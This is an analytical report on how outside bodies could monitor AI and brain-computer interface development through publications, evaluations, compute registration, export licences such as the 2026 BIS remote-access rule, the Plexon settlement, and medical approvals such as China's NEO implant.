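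The OPCW's routine inspections cover fewer chemicals than the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon, because they depend on lists of chemicals and on quantities. BZ, a drug that causes delirium, is listed, so a plant must declare it above 1 kilogram a year and may receive inspectors above 10 kilograms. Fentanyl is not listed, and plants that make unlisted organic chemicals become subject to inspection only at around 200 tonnes a year, far more than a laboratory would need to develop an incapacitating drug. A member state can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, but none did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

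The OPCW's remit is also limited to chemicals. An implant designed to release an incapacitating drug could count as a chemical weapon because the drug would cause the harm, but an electrode or magnetic coil that had the same effect would not, so OPCW inspectors would have no authority to look for it.

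## Research outputs as evidence

An outside body with no right to enter a laboratory can still read what the laboratory publishes. These research outputs include papers, preprints (papers posted online before peer review), patents, released code and models, benchmark results, and clinical trial registrations. Reading them is the least intrusive kind of monitoring because the laboratory has already made them public, but they mostly show what it was willing to reveal.

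### From papers to indicators

The simplest indicator is a count, such as the number of papers on neural decoding that a country publishes each year. A count gives a minor paper the same weight as a breakthrough, so analysts often look only at the most cited papers, although citations take years to accumulate. A company may also apply to patent one invention in five countries, so analysts group these applications into a "family" and count each family once.

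| Output | Common indicator | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Number on a topic, by country or laboratory | Days after the authors finish writing |
| Journal paper | Number, or number among the most cited | Months to over a year after submission |
| Patent application | Number of families | 18 months after the first filing |
| Released model or code | What outsiders can make it do | Weeks to many months after training |
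| Benchmark result | Score | Days to months after the test |
| Trial registration | Number of trials and planned participants | Often none, since many trials register before they begin |

Patent applications are usually published eighteen months after filing. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a competitor could by then reach the same capability with about a fifth of the compute. Governments can also keep patents secret, as Britain did in the 1930s with the physicist Leo Szilard's patent on the nuclear chain reaction. A released model is better evidence because outsiders can test it, but developers may release a model months after training it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later.

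Trial registrations can give warning well before any approval. US law normally requires trials to be registered within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. But it exempts small studies of whether a device is feasible, and the first human tests of brain implants are often such studies. Neuralink implanted its device in its first participant in January 2024, before the trial appeared in the main US register.

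### A million papers on the brain

*Unveiling the Neurotechnology Landscape* (Hain, Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2023) mapped neurotechnology for UNESCO using papers and patents. The researchers began with just over a million English-language neuroscience papers from 2000 to 2021 and kept the 2,000 most cited from each year. Software sorted these into 218 topics, and the language model GPT-4 picked out 109 that might lead to neurotechnology. The researchers then used each topic's main keywords to search a worldwide patent database for texts with a similar meaning. They kept only inventions with applications at two or more patent offices, including at least one of the five largest.

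This search found just over 12,000 patent families from 2000 to 2020. Applicants in the United States accounted for 47%, those in South Korea for 11% and those in China for 10%. Six countries together accounted for 87%. The highly cited papers were almost as concentrated. The United States produced 40% of them, Britain 9% and Germany 7%. Some 70% of countries produced fewer than ten each over the whole period.

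Some countries rank very differently in patents and highly cited papers. South Korea came second in patents but fourteenth in papers, while Britain came eighth in patents and second in papers. Hain and colleagues interpret the difference as a measure of how well a country turns knowledge into inventions. It could equally reflect which industries a country has and how readily they patent, so a monitor couldn't use either ranking alone to decide which countries' laboratories to watch.

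The headline growth figures are also easy to misread. The 35-fold growth in neuroscience publications reported in the study's summary compares one year's papers with the running total after 22 years. A field that published the same number of papers every year would show a 22-fold rise on this measure. The number of papers published per year rose less than threefold, from about 35,000 to over 90,000.

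A more serious problem for a monitor is that many of the patents may have little to do with brains. The largest holders were IBM, with 126 families, and Ping An Technology, part of a Chinese insurance group, with 105. The most common technical category was learning methods for "computer systems based on biological models", the patent classification for artificial neural networks. Between 2015 and 2020, yearly applications rose by 355% in computer technology and by 92% in medical technology. Hain and colleagues are partly right that neurotechnology and AI are growing together, but a search that starts from neuroscience vocabulary will probably also collect ordinary machine learning patents.

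Using a different search, IPOS International's *Neurotechnology* (2022) reported more than 64,000 neurotechnology inventions in a decade, over five times what Hain and colleagues found in two decades. Hain and colleagues' requirement of applications at two or more patent offices removes duplicates and weak patents, which suits a study of innovation. It also removes inventions protected only in their home country, as a military contractor's might well be. Even a perfect count would show where research takes place but not whether anyone could use a decoder on an unwilling person.

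### Counting AI papers

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used software to classify papers by topic and found that the number of AI papers rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 242,000 in 2023. China published 23% of the 2023 total and received nearly 70% of the AI patents granted that year. But American institutions contributed to 50 of that year's 100 most cited AI papers, and Chinese institutions to 34.

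A monitor could therefore conclude that either country was ahead, depending on the indicator. It would learn little from either conclusion about the most capable models, because companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, while universities led in highly cited research. Paper counts mainly measure academic activity, and dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first outside academia.

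### What laboratories hold back

Secrecy distorts comparisons of research output between laboratories. If one laboratory completes 100 projects and publishes half, while another completes 200 and publishes a tenth, the first will have 50 papers and the second only 20. An analyst who knew what share of its projects each laboratory published could correct for this, but a secretive laboratory will rarely disclose that figure. It is also most likely to withhold its most valuable or dangerous projects.

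Leading AI companies now withhold much information about their research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the index's questions also changed. When an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the company did not disclose the model's design or its cost per problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

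Companies still announce what their models can do, because doing so attracts customers and investors. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions mathematical advances from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. So outsiders can often learn about a new capability without learning how the company produced it or who else could reproduce it.

Such announcements can also be wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing papers that the keeper of a list of the problems had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A monitor who believed the claim would have greatly overestimated the model's abilities.

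### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's mathematics releases of autumn 2026 were much stronger evidence, but they came out after the capability already existed. *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company began training an internal model on 28 August. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that finding the solution took 88 hours and formalising and verifying it took another 17. The model must therefore have been able to do this work by about 4 September, a week after its training began.

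Such speed suggests that OpenAI started from an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Someone monitoring large training runs might therefore not have noticed anything new, and publications offered no evidence from this model until the company chose to announce the result.

The Navier–Stokes work reportedly involved more than 10,000 AI agents and about 130 billion tokens of output. OpenAI has not published the model's size. If the model used 400 billion parameters for each token, at 2 FLOP per parameter, generating the output took about $10^{23}$ FLOP, or about a hundredth of the EU's training threshold. This estimate excludes the compute used to process the text that the agents read.

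On 21 September OpenAI said the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but did not say which ones. It released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, 39 days after training began. They were grouped into 372 families, each containing a main result and its consequences or alternative proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that OpenAI gave no release date for the model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all of the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, so reproducing the capability would not require another swarm of agents.

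Outsiders could check some of this work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A Lean proof shows that the argument is sound, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the result is new and important. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Since 17 of the 722 papers changed within a day, there is reason for caution about the rest, especially those without a Lean version.

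Mathematicians told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. This matters less for monitoring, because even an unreadable proof shows the minimum that a model can do, if the proof is correct and the model produced it without human help.

To estimate how reliable the model is, she would also need to know how often it failed. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in the summer, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had tried without success. In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, or about 11 for every family it published. This ratio isn't a success rate, because one family can cover several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

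An independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to publish the model, prompts and compute behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI disclosed estimates of the compute used. It withheld the prompts and the model's name, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports. Without them, an outside body could not repeat the test even with access to OpenAI's models.

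Publishing a proof about fluids carries little risk and brings prestige, but some mathematics is more sensitive. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, produced results in lattice cryptography, a branch of mathematics used to design encryption, and Willison mentions that Anthropic had used Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses. Both companies chose to disclose this work. An intelligence agency that found a way to break a widely used cipher would have strong reasons to keep it secret, so published mathematics is a poor guide to the capability a monitor would most want to detect.

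### The missing fission papers

Sometimes the absence of publications is itself evidence. The best-known case involves Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who in 1940 had discovered, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger. In 1942, while serving in the armed forces, he searched foreign scientific journals for new work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. He concluded that these countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

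Flyorov was right about the Americans and the British. American physicists had begun withholding fission papers in 1940. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says that the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work. His inference was a good lead, but the Soviet government also had spies who could check it.

The wartime silence about fission research was probably less complete than is usually described. Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission in Berlin, and his colleagues kept publishing some of their work during the war, even though Germany had its own uranium project. Someone who looked only for missing papers would have suspected the Americans more than the Germans. Continued publication is therefore weak evidence that a country has no secret programme.

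Soviet scientists had also learned from papers that did appear. In the February *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) cited recent papers, most of them from abroad, to argue for research into military uses of atomic energy. Those papers showed what might be possible, and when such papers stopped appearing, it suggested that someone was trying to do it.

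### Would silence mean anything today?

Flyorov's inference worked because the lack of new fission papers was hard to explain any other way. Fission was an exciting new subject on which physicists had published about a hundred papers in 1939, and few of them had commercial secrets to protect.

A monitor should judge a field's silence by how likely it would be with and without a secret programme. Suppose she initially puts the chance of a programme at 10%, and a programme would cause silence 90% of the time. If the field would otherwise fall silent only 5% of the time, silence is 18 times as likely with a programme as without one, and her estimate rises to 67%. If commercial secrecy would cause silence 60% of the time anyway, her estimate rises only to 14%. These figures are invented, but the second case is much closer to a frontier AI company today.

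Silence also takes time to recognise. If a group publishes at an average rate of $r$ papers a month, and the papers appear independently, the chance of seeing none in $t$ months by accident is

$$P = e^{-rt}$$

A group that normally publishes two papers a month would go three months without one by chance only 0.2% of the time. A group that publishes four a year would do so 37% of the time, and a monitor would have to wait nine months for that probability to fall to 5%. Papers submitted before the group went quiet may keep appearing in the meantime.

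Junk papers can hide a real decline in published research. Sokolov (2026), in *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026*, found that 23.6% of the retractions in 2025 involved computer-generated content. This shows that fabricated papers get into journals, but not how many, since retracted papers are a tiny share of all papers. A state could also publish unimportant work under the names of scientists who had moved to a secret project. The monitor would do better to follow particular researchers and methods than to count papers on a topic.

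A halt in publication is more informative when scientists have no commercial reason for it. University researchers who decode speech from brain scans need papers for their careers, so it would be odd if several groups in one country stopped publishing on that subject in the same year while continuing to publish on others. Their continued output on other subjects helps rule out a funding cut or a war, which would reduce all of their work. It would be less odd for an implant company to stop publishing before launching a product.

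If governments banned some kinds of AI research, as some proposals would, a lack of publications on those subjects could become harder to interpret, because both violators and those who obeyed the ban would stop publishing on them.

### Published evaluations

A published evaluation comes closer to measuring capability than a count of papers does, because it records how well a model performed a task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of its test tasks. It then reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. If one model has a horizon of one hour and another has a horizon of ten, a monitor could tell that the second can do much longer pieces of work unaided.

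The best models now exceed what this test can reliably measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A model that could do a week's work might therefore get much the same result as one that could do a month's. METR would need many longer tasks to tell them apart, and these take more time and money to write and to try out on people.

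After its models reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks, OpenAI turned to unsolved research problems, which avoid this ceiling. In February 2026 the company ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Experts may need weeks to check a single long proof, while a benchmark with known answers takes minutes to mark.

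The tested model may also differ from the one in use. The Decoder reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests, found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 did worse than the preview it had tested earlier. An outsider relying on the earlier score would have overestimated the released model. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a supposedly independent mathematics benchmark, also became public only after the company reported a record score on it. Funding alone doesn't make a score wrong, but a treaty body would want tests that no developer had paid for or seen in advance.

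The greatest limitation is that outside evaluators can test only the models they can get. Companies submit models they plan to sell, and anyone can download open models, but a developer with a secret model would not offer it to an evaluator such as METR.

### Where the specialists go

Hiring can give earlier warning than any of these outputs, because a laboratory has to recruit people before they can produce results. Job advertisements show which skills it lacks, and professional profiles and author lists show who has joined. For example, NPR mentions that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, was among the mathematicians trying to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If an AI company that had only studied software began hiring virologists, or a headset maker began hiring neurosurgeons, a monitor would have reason to ask why.

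Most such moves have innocent explanations. An AI company may hire virologists to test whether its model gives dangerous advice. A state can also assign people to a project without advertising the jobs, though their absence from their old jobs is harder to hide. In 1943, a foreign observer who knew that the Soviet army had taken a fission specialist away from the front could have inferred that Moscow was working on an atomic bomb, much as Flyorov had inferred about the West.

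## Licences, permits and filings as evidence

Laboratories can choose what to publish, but they often have to give a government information before they can import certain chips, release a model or put an implant in a patient. The resulting licences, permits and filings give monitors a record of who wanted to do what, and when.

An export licence allows a seller to send a particular item to a particular buyer. If training or releasing an AI model required a permit, the developer would have to wait for an authority to approve it. Under a duty to notify, the developer only has to inform the authority before going ahead. Medical regulators authorise trials of a device and later decide whether the manufacturer may sell it.

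| Record | Who files it | When | What a monitor could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence application | Seller | Before shipping | Buyer, item, quantity and stated use |
| Registration for large-scale compute (proposed) | AI developer | Before training | Who plans a large run, and where |
| EU notification | AI developer | Within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of knowing it will | That a large model exists or is on its way |
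| Chinese filing of a generative AI service | Company offering the service | Before public launch | The service and the company behind it |
| Application for an implant trial | Company or hospital | Usually before the first operation | The device, its purpose and the number of patients |
| Application for device approval | Manufacturer | After trials, before sale | How well the device works for one medical use |

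Applicants who might be refused have a reason to understate a project's size or risks, and governments check only a small share of what applicants tell them. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025 and carried out 1,840 checks on the users of exported goods in the fiscal year. Even if each check concerned a different application, the checks would cover at most about 6% of applications, though BIS presumably concentrates on the riskier ones. Only 54 of the checks took place before shipment. An unchecked application therefore records the seller's claims about the buyer without showing what the buyer did.

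### Registration before training

The UN Scientific Advisory Board proposes that cloud companies check whether a developer has given notice before a large training run, and suggests that this system could develop into licensing. Developers would have to register first, and only certified developers from participating countries would get large amounts of compute, which would give companies a reason to comply. The Board points out that private companies already do similar work; for example, banks check identities to prevent money laundering.

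The register would show who was training large models and where. Suppliers would all have to report to the same register, because separate checks by each supplier could miss a developer that used several. For example, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and a developer might rent 1,500 from each of two companies that never compared records. The proposal is the view of the Board's independent scientists, not UN policy.

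The EU already has a weaker system. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the AI Act's compute threshold or learning that they will meet it. Since developers plan large runs in advance, a notification could arrive before training has finished. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to train, and cloud companies do not have to check for a notification. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold, but this was a forecast rather than a count of notifications.

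In China, a company must file a generative AI service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering it to the public if the service could influence public opinion. This duty applies regardless of how much compute went into the model. The regulator's published lists had 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The review mainly covers the content of a service's answers, including those on politically sensitive subjects.

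Comparing hundreds of Chinese filings with tens of European models would not show which side had the more dangerous AI. Many of the Chinese services may be small products built on the same few models, and a company would not need to file a powerful model that it used only for its own research.

### Renting 750 chips

A US rule of November 2026 requires companies to identify who is using large amounts of computing power, although its purpose is to restrict China's access. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that they could apparently rent time on them in other countries.

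The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Twenty-two countries are under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

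National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is then

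$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000} = 750\ \text{H100s}$$

TechCrunch reached the same figure, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could perform in a year

$$750 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is just below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. The same chips could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in a little over four months.

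TPP measures how fast a customer can compute, not how much total computing it does. Renting 7,500 H100s for five weeks would provide about as much computing as renting 750 for a year, but it would exceed the threshold tenfold. A customer willing to wait could therefore train a fairly large model without anyone having to apply for a licence. TPP also counts two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation. A developer who could train entirely with 8-bit numbers might get $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP a year from the same 750 chips.

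Computing power at different sites counts together only if the data centres are "linked", meaning they share resources and workloads over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might count them together. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips at each of five unlinked sites might not appear in any licence application.

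The paperwork behind the licences may be more useful to a monitor than the licences themselves. The US Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. The bureau also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt, but only if the exporter reports each month who the parties and their parents are, where the chips are going, and the product, total processing performance, quantity and date. The US government would learn of an early March sale by the first business day of April. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates need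 a licence unless only preapproved organisations are involved.

Data centres that already supplied the covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. If they all applied, BIS would have a list of the foreign data centres that sell the most computing power to Chinese companies. But according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, BIS now says its rules have prohibited these services since 2023. An operator who applied might be admitting to past violations, so some may quietly end the service or continue it without telling anyone.

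The records also depend on the rule surviving in court. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. If a court agreed that BIS needed one, companies could stop collecting much of this information.

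Even under the rule, some important activity needs no licence. Companies can rent chips for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or posts to users, if they file a statement with BIS. A monitor would still have to check that the chips did nothing else. The government had never enforced its control on exporting model weights, and the rule formally removes it. US licensing will therefore show much more about where chips go than about where the models trained on them go.

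Countries that host data centres can also collect information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A monitor with access to American and Malaysian records could compare American chip sales with Malaysian imports, and check whether the reported power use matches what that many chips would need.

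### Eight years without a definition

BIS can write a rule for AI chips based on their speed, but it has not found an equivalent measure for brain-computer interfaces. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the US government to control "emerging" technologies that are essential to national security. Before controlling a technology, officials must consider how far other countries have developed it, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would slow its spread.

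In November 2018 BIS listed BCIs among the candidates for export control and asked for comments. It received about 13 on BCIs. One respondent pointed out that the technology was already available in other countries, including members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls. Another warned that strict American rules could drive research abroad, citing the earlier effect of export controls on the US satellite industry.

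In a second notice, issued in October 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) asked whether BCI software was developing faster than sensors, whether controls on software would do more damage than controls on hardware, and which parts of the technology the government would most need to monitor. The notice described a BCI as a direct pathway between "an enhanced or wired brain" and an external device, with information flowing in both directions. Read strictly, this definition would exclude a speech decoder that reads brain activity without stimulating the brain.

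Most of the 18 comments argued that BCIs help paralysed patients and should not be controlled. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Could Harm Innovation, Use of Brain-Computer Tech, BIS Hears* describes several of the comments. Synchron, the implant company, wanted controls only on non-medical BCIs. Medtronic, a large medical device maker, said controls could interfere with clinical trials abroad and require licences for sharing technology with foreign employees in the United States. Carmakers hoped to use BCIs to help drivers with slow reactions avoid crashes. Alik Widge, a neurotechnology researcher at the University of Minnesota, called controls premature because no working BCI could augment human abilities.

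Widge's objection was reasonable in 2021, and evidence of augmentation is still weak. Synchron's proposal would spare patients but would also exempt nearly every existing implant, including those a military laboratory might want to copy. A monitor would get records mainly of headsets and experimental devices, and only if exporters correctly described them as non-medical.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Brain Computer Interface (BCI) Two-Day Hybrid Conference at the Department of Commerce* (2023) announced a meeting that February with 17 invited speakers, because BIS considered 18 comments too few and the technology had advanced. No rule followed. Export Law Blog's *Company Fined $1.7M for Export of Animal Mind-Reading Machine*, written after an August 2026 settlement, found that BIS had still not decided whether to control BCIs as such. An American company can therefore send most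 neural recording equipment abroad without a licence, unless the buyer or its plans make one necessary.

### Eight systems for a military academy

The settlement concerned a buyer on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports require a licence. In December 2021, BIS added China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its research institutes to the list. It suspected them of supporting the Chinese military, including through research on "purported brain-control weaponry". After that, American companies needed a licence to send the academy any item that US export rules cover, even an ordinary one.

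Plexon, a Texas company that makes neural recording systems, sent eight of them to the academy without a licence. Each system collects signals from electrodes in an animal's brain and identifies the activity of individual neurons. Mondaq puts their value, with accessories, at about $180,000. MLex's *US BIS announces enforcement settlement with Plexon Inc* (2026) gives the dates of the alleged violations.

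| Date | Event | What a monitor could learn from public records |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | BIS lists the academy | The US government suspects it of research on brain-control weapons |
| 10 February 2022 to 30 August 2023 | Plexon exports eight systems | Nothing, since Plexon did not apply for a licence |
| 14 August 2026 | BIS announces the settlement | The buyer, the product, the quantity and the approximate value |

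The public therefore learned of the first export four and a half years later, and of the last almost three years later. By then, the academy could have finished several series of experiments. BIS must have known earlier, but it did not say when or how it found out.

Plexon may not have known the final buyer. According to Export Law Blog, the academy ordered the systems through Plexon's Asian distributor, and there is no indication that the distributor told Plexon who the customer was. Plexon was liable anyway, because the law does not require intent. The company could easily have missed the problem, according to Mondaq, because it normally exports its products without a licence. The distributor's sales records were probably the best evidence at the time, but no monitor had access to them.

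Searching trade records for neurotechnology might not have helped either. The charges listed the systems under export code 4A994.k, part of a heading for lightly controlled computers and related equipment. An analyst looking for brain research would have to know product and supplier names, because a neural recorder would share the code with ordinary electronics.

The sale is fairly good evidence that the academy was studying neural activity in animals, but weak evidence of a weapon, because laboratories use the same systems in ordinary neuroscience. Export Law Blog also notes that the equipment only records signals, without sending any back, so it did not meet BIS's 2021 description of a BCI. Controlling a brain would also require a way to stimulate it.

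Plexon agreed to a penalty of $1.7 million, more than nine times the value of the sales. It will not have to pay if it completes an external audit of its export procedures and commits no further violations for five years. The case may still lead other suppliers to ask their distributors who the final customers are, which would create new records.

Better records help only if someone reads them. In October 2026 BIS announced a $2 million settlement with Lambda Research, an American company that makes optical design software. Lambda had also sold through distributors, but the transaction documents named the final customer, according to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). Lambda had no written export procedures or trained staff, and it kept providing software updates to an existing customer after BIS put that customer on the Entity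 List. A company that regularly updates its software has a continuing record of who uses it, which a maker of laboratory hardware may lack.

### A ban that produces no filings

On 22 October 2026 the US Treasury proposed to prohibit Americans from making most new private investments in companies that develop or produce BCIs and are based in, or controlled from, China or other "countries of concern". According to Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026), the proposal applies to implants, headsets and their software, whatever their intended use. By covering all BCIs, with no technical threshold such as a number of electrodes, the Treasury avoids having to define which ones are dangerous. For quantum sensing, the same proposal would prohibit investment only if the technology is meant for military, government intelligence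 or mass-surveillance use.

An American who put $40,000 into a Chinese start-up making EEG headsets for video games would therefore break the rule. A monitor who learned of this violation would know something about where the money went, but almost nothing about how dangerous the technology is.

For some other technologies, American investors can go ahead with a deal if they notify the Treasury, which gives the government a record of who is funding which company. The Treasury's proposal has no such option for BCIs, so investors who obey the ban will have no deals to report. The Treasury also does not plan, for now, to publish a list of the companies covered. Requiring notification instead would have kept less American money out of Chinese neurotechnology, but it would have given the US government much more information about the field.

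The ban would also leave most foreign investors free to fund the same companies. *Brain-computer interfaces in China* (Kovalev, 2026) cites a report that Chinese BCI companies raised about $1.08 billion in the first half of 2026, three times as much as in all of 2025. One of them, Neuracle, is preparing to sell shares to the public. Americans could generally buy those shares, because the proposal exempts publicly traded shares unless the investor gains special influence over the company. A monitor may learn more about a company's research from the documents it must publish before listing its shares than from any investment rule.

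### What the NEO approval revealed

China's medical regulator approved NEO, a brain implant made by Neuracle, for sale on 13 March 2026. *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (Dhawan, 2026) calls it the first invasive BCI for movement that any country has approved for routine use outside a clinical trial. The implant is the size of a coin and has eight electrodes that rest on the membrane around the brain. When a patient with a spinal cord injury imagines moving a hand, a computer decodes the signals and controls a soft robotic glove that helps the hand grip.

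The evidence behind the approval is more detailed than anything in an export licence. Qubit's *Kína engedélyezte a világ első, bénulás kezelésére alkalmas agyi implantátum klinikai használatát* (2026) reports that 32 people had received the device and that all of them could use the glove to grip objects they could not grip before. The researchers had 18 months of safety data. Avinash Singh, a BCI researcher in Sydney, considers the number of participants very low. A trial of 32 people is enough to show that the device can do something useful, but a rare side effect might not appear in it.

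A monitor could have anticipated the approval from less obvious records. China's health insurance agency had created price categories for BCI procedures about a year earlier, before there was any product to put in them. NEO received its billing code within 48 hours of approval, according to Dhawan, or after nine days, according to Kovalev. China's fast-track review also requires an applicant to hold a Chinese patent on the device's core mechanism, so a monitor can look for the patent. In July 2026, a second Chinese company, NeuroXess, announced that its implant had entered this review (Qi, 2026, *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*).

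The order in which devices win approval is a poor guide to how advanced they are. NEO has eight electrodes and does not penetrate the brain, while NeuroXess has a 256-channel grid that lies on the brain's surface. A simpler device that stays outside the brain's membrane is probably easier to prove safe. The most capable decoders may remain in trials for years, and a military laboratory with no plans to sell a device would not apply for approval.

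Records of trials also differ between countries. Kovalev explains that a Chinese hospital can review the laboratory and animal tests itself and start testing an implant in people. Since May 2026 it has only had to notify the National Health Commission, which can stop the study later. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews these tests before a study begins, but it normally keeps the application confidential. The US government may therefore hold a detailed file on an implant study that no outsider can see, while China's national authorities may have little more than a notice.

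A monitor would learn little about misuse from either country's approval process. Dhawan points out that regulators assess whether a device is safe and effective for its medical purpose. They do not decide who controls the recordings, how long a company may keep them or whether it may use them to train AI. An approval for restoring hand movement is good evidence that the device can decode an intention to move, but it doesn't show whether anyone is using the recordings to infer something else.

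### Records made for one government

All these systems mainly record people who comply with them. In the Plexon case, the exporter never applied for a licence. In the server-smuggling case of March 2026, prosecutors say that the goods went to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. BIS values the alleged exports at $2.5 billion. A licence application in a front company's name would have pointed a monitor to the wrong buyer. A lack of applications is therefore weak evidence that a country has no dangerous project, especially if the project can use domestic chips or homemade recording equipment.

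Changes in policy can also look like changes in activity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for exports to companies on the Entity List, or about 44 a month over four years. BIS granted only 16 in the last nine months of 2025, fewer than two a month. The monthly rate fell by 96%, but the Chinese companies' demand for American technology surely did not fall by that much. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for exports of certain chips to China with case-by-case review. More approvals after that date would not show that Chinese laboratories had become more active. Applications would be a better measure of demand than approvals, though companies also apply less often when they expect to be refused.

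Countries require licences for different things. BIS acknowledges that American controls still differ from those of US allies, particularly for chipmaking equipment. China has its own lists, and Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that China will add 40 products, including some in AI and biotechnology, to those that exporters must register before shipping. A laboratory that buys similar equipment from two countries could therefore appear in the records of only one.

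Much of the useful detail is also secret. US law generally keeps individual export licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. BIS publishes totals, penalties and the Entity List, but a total of 30,500 applications does not show who is building a large cluster. Companies would object to sharing the rest because the files contain customers' names, quantities and plans that competitors would like to see.

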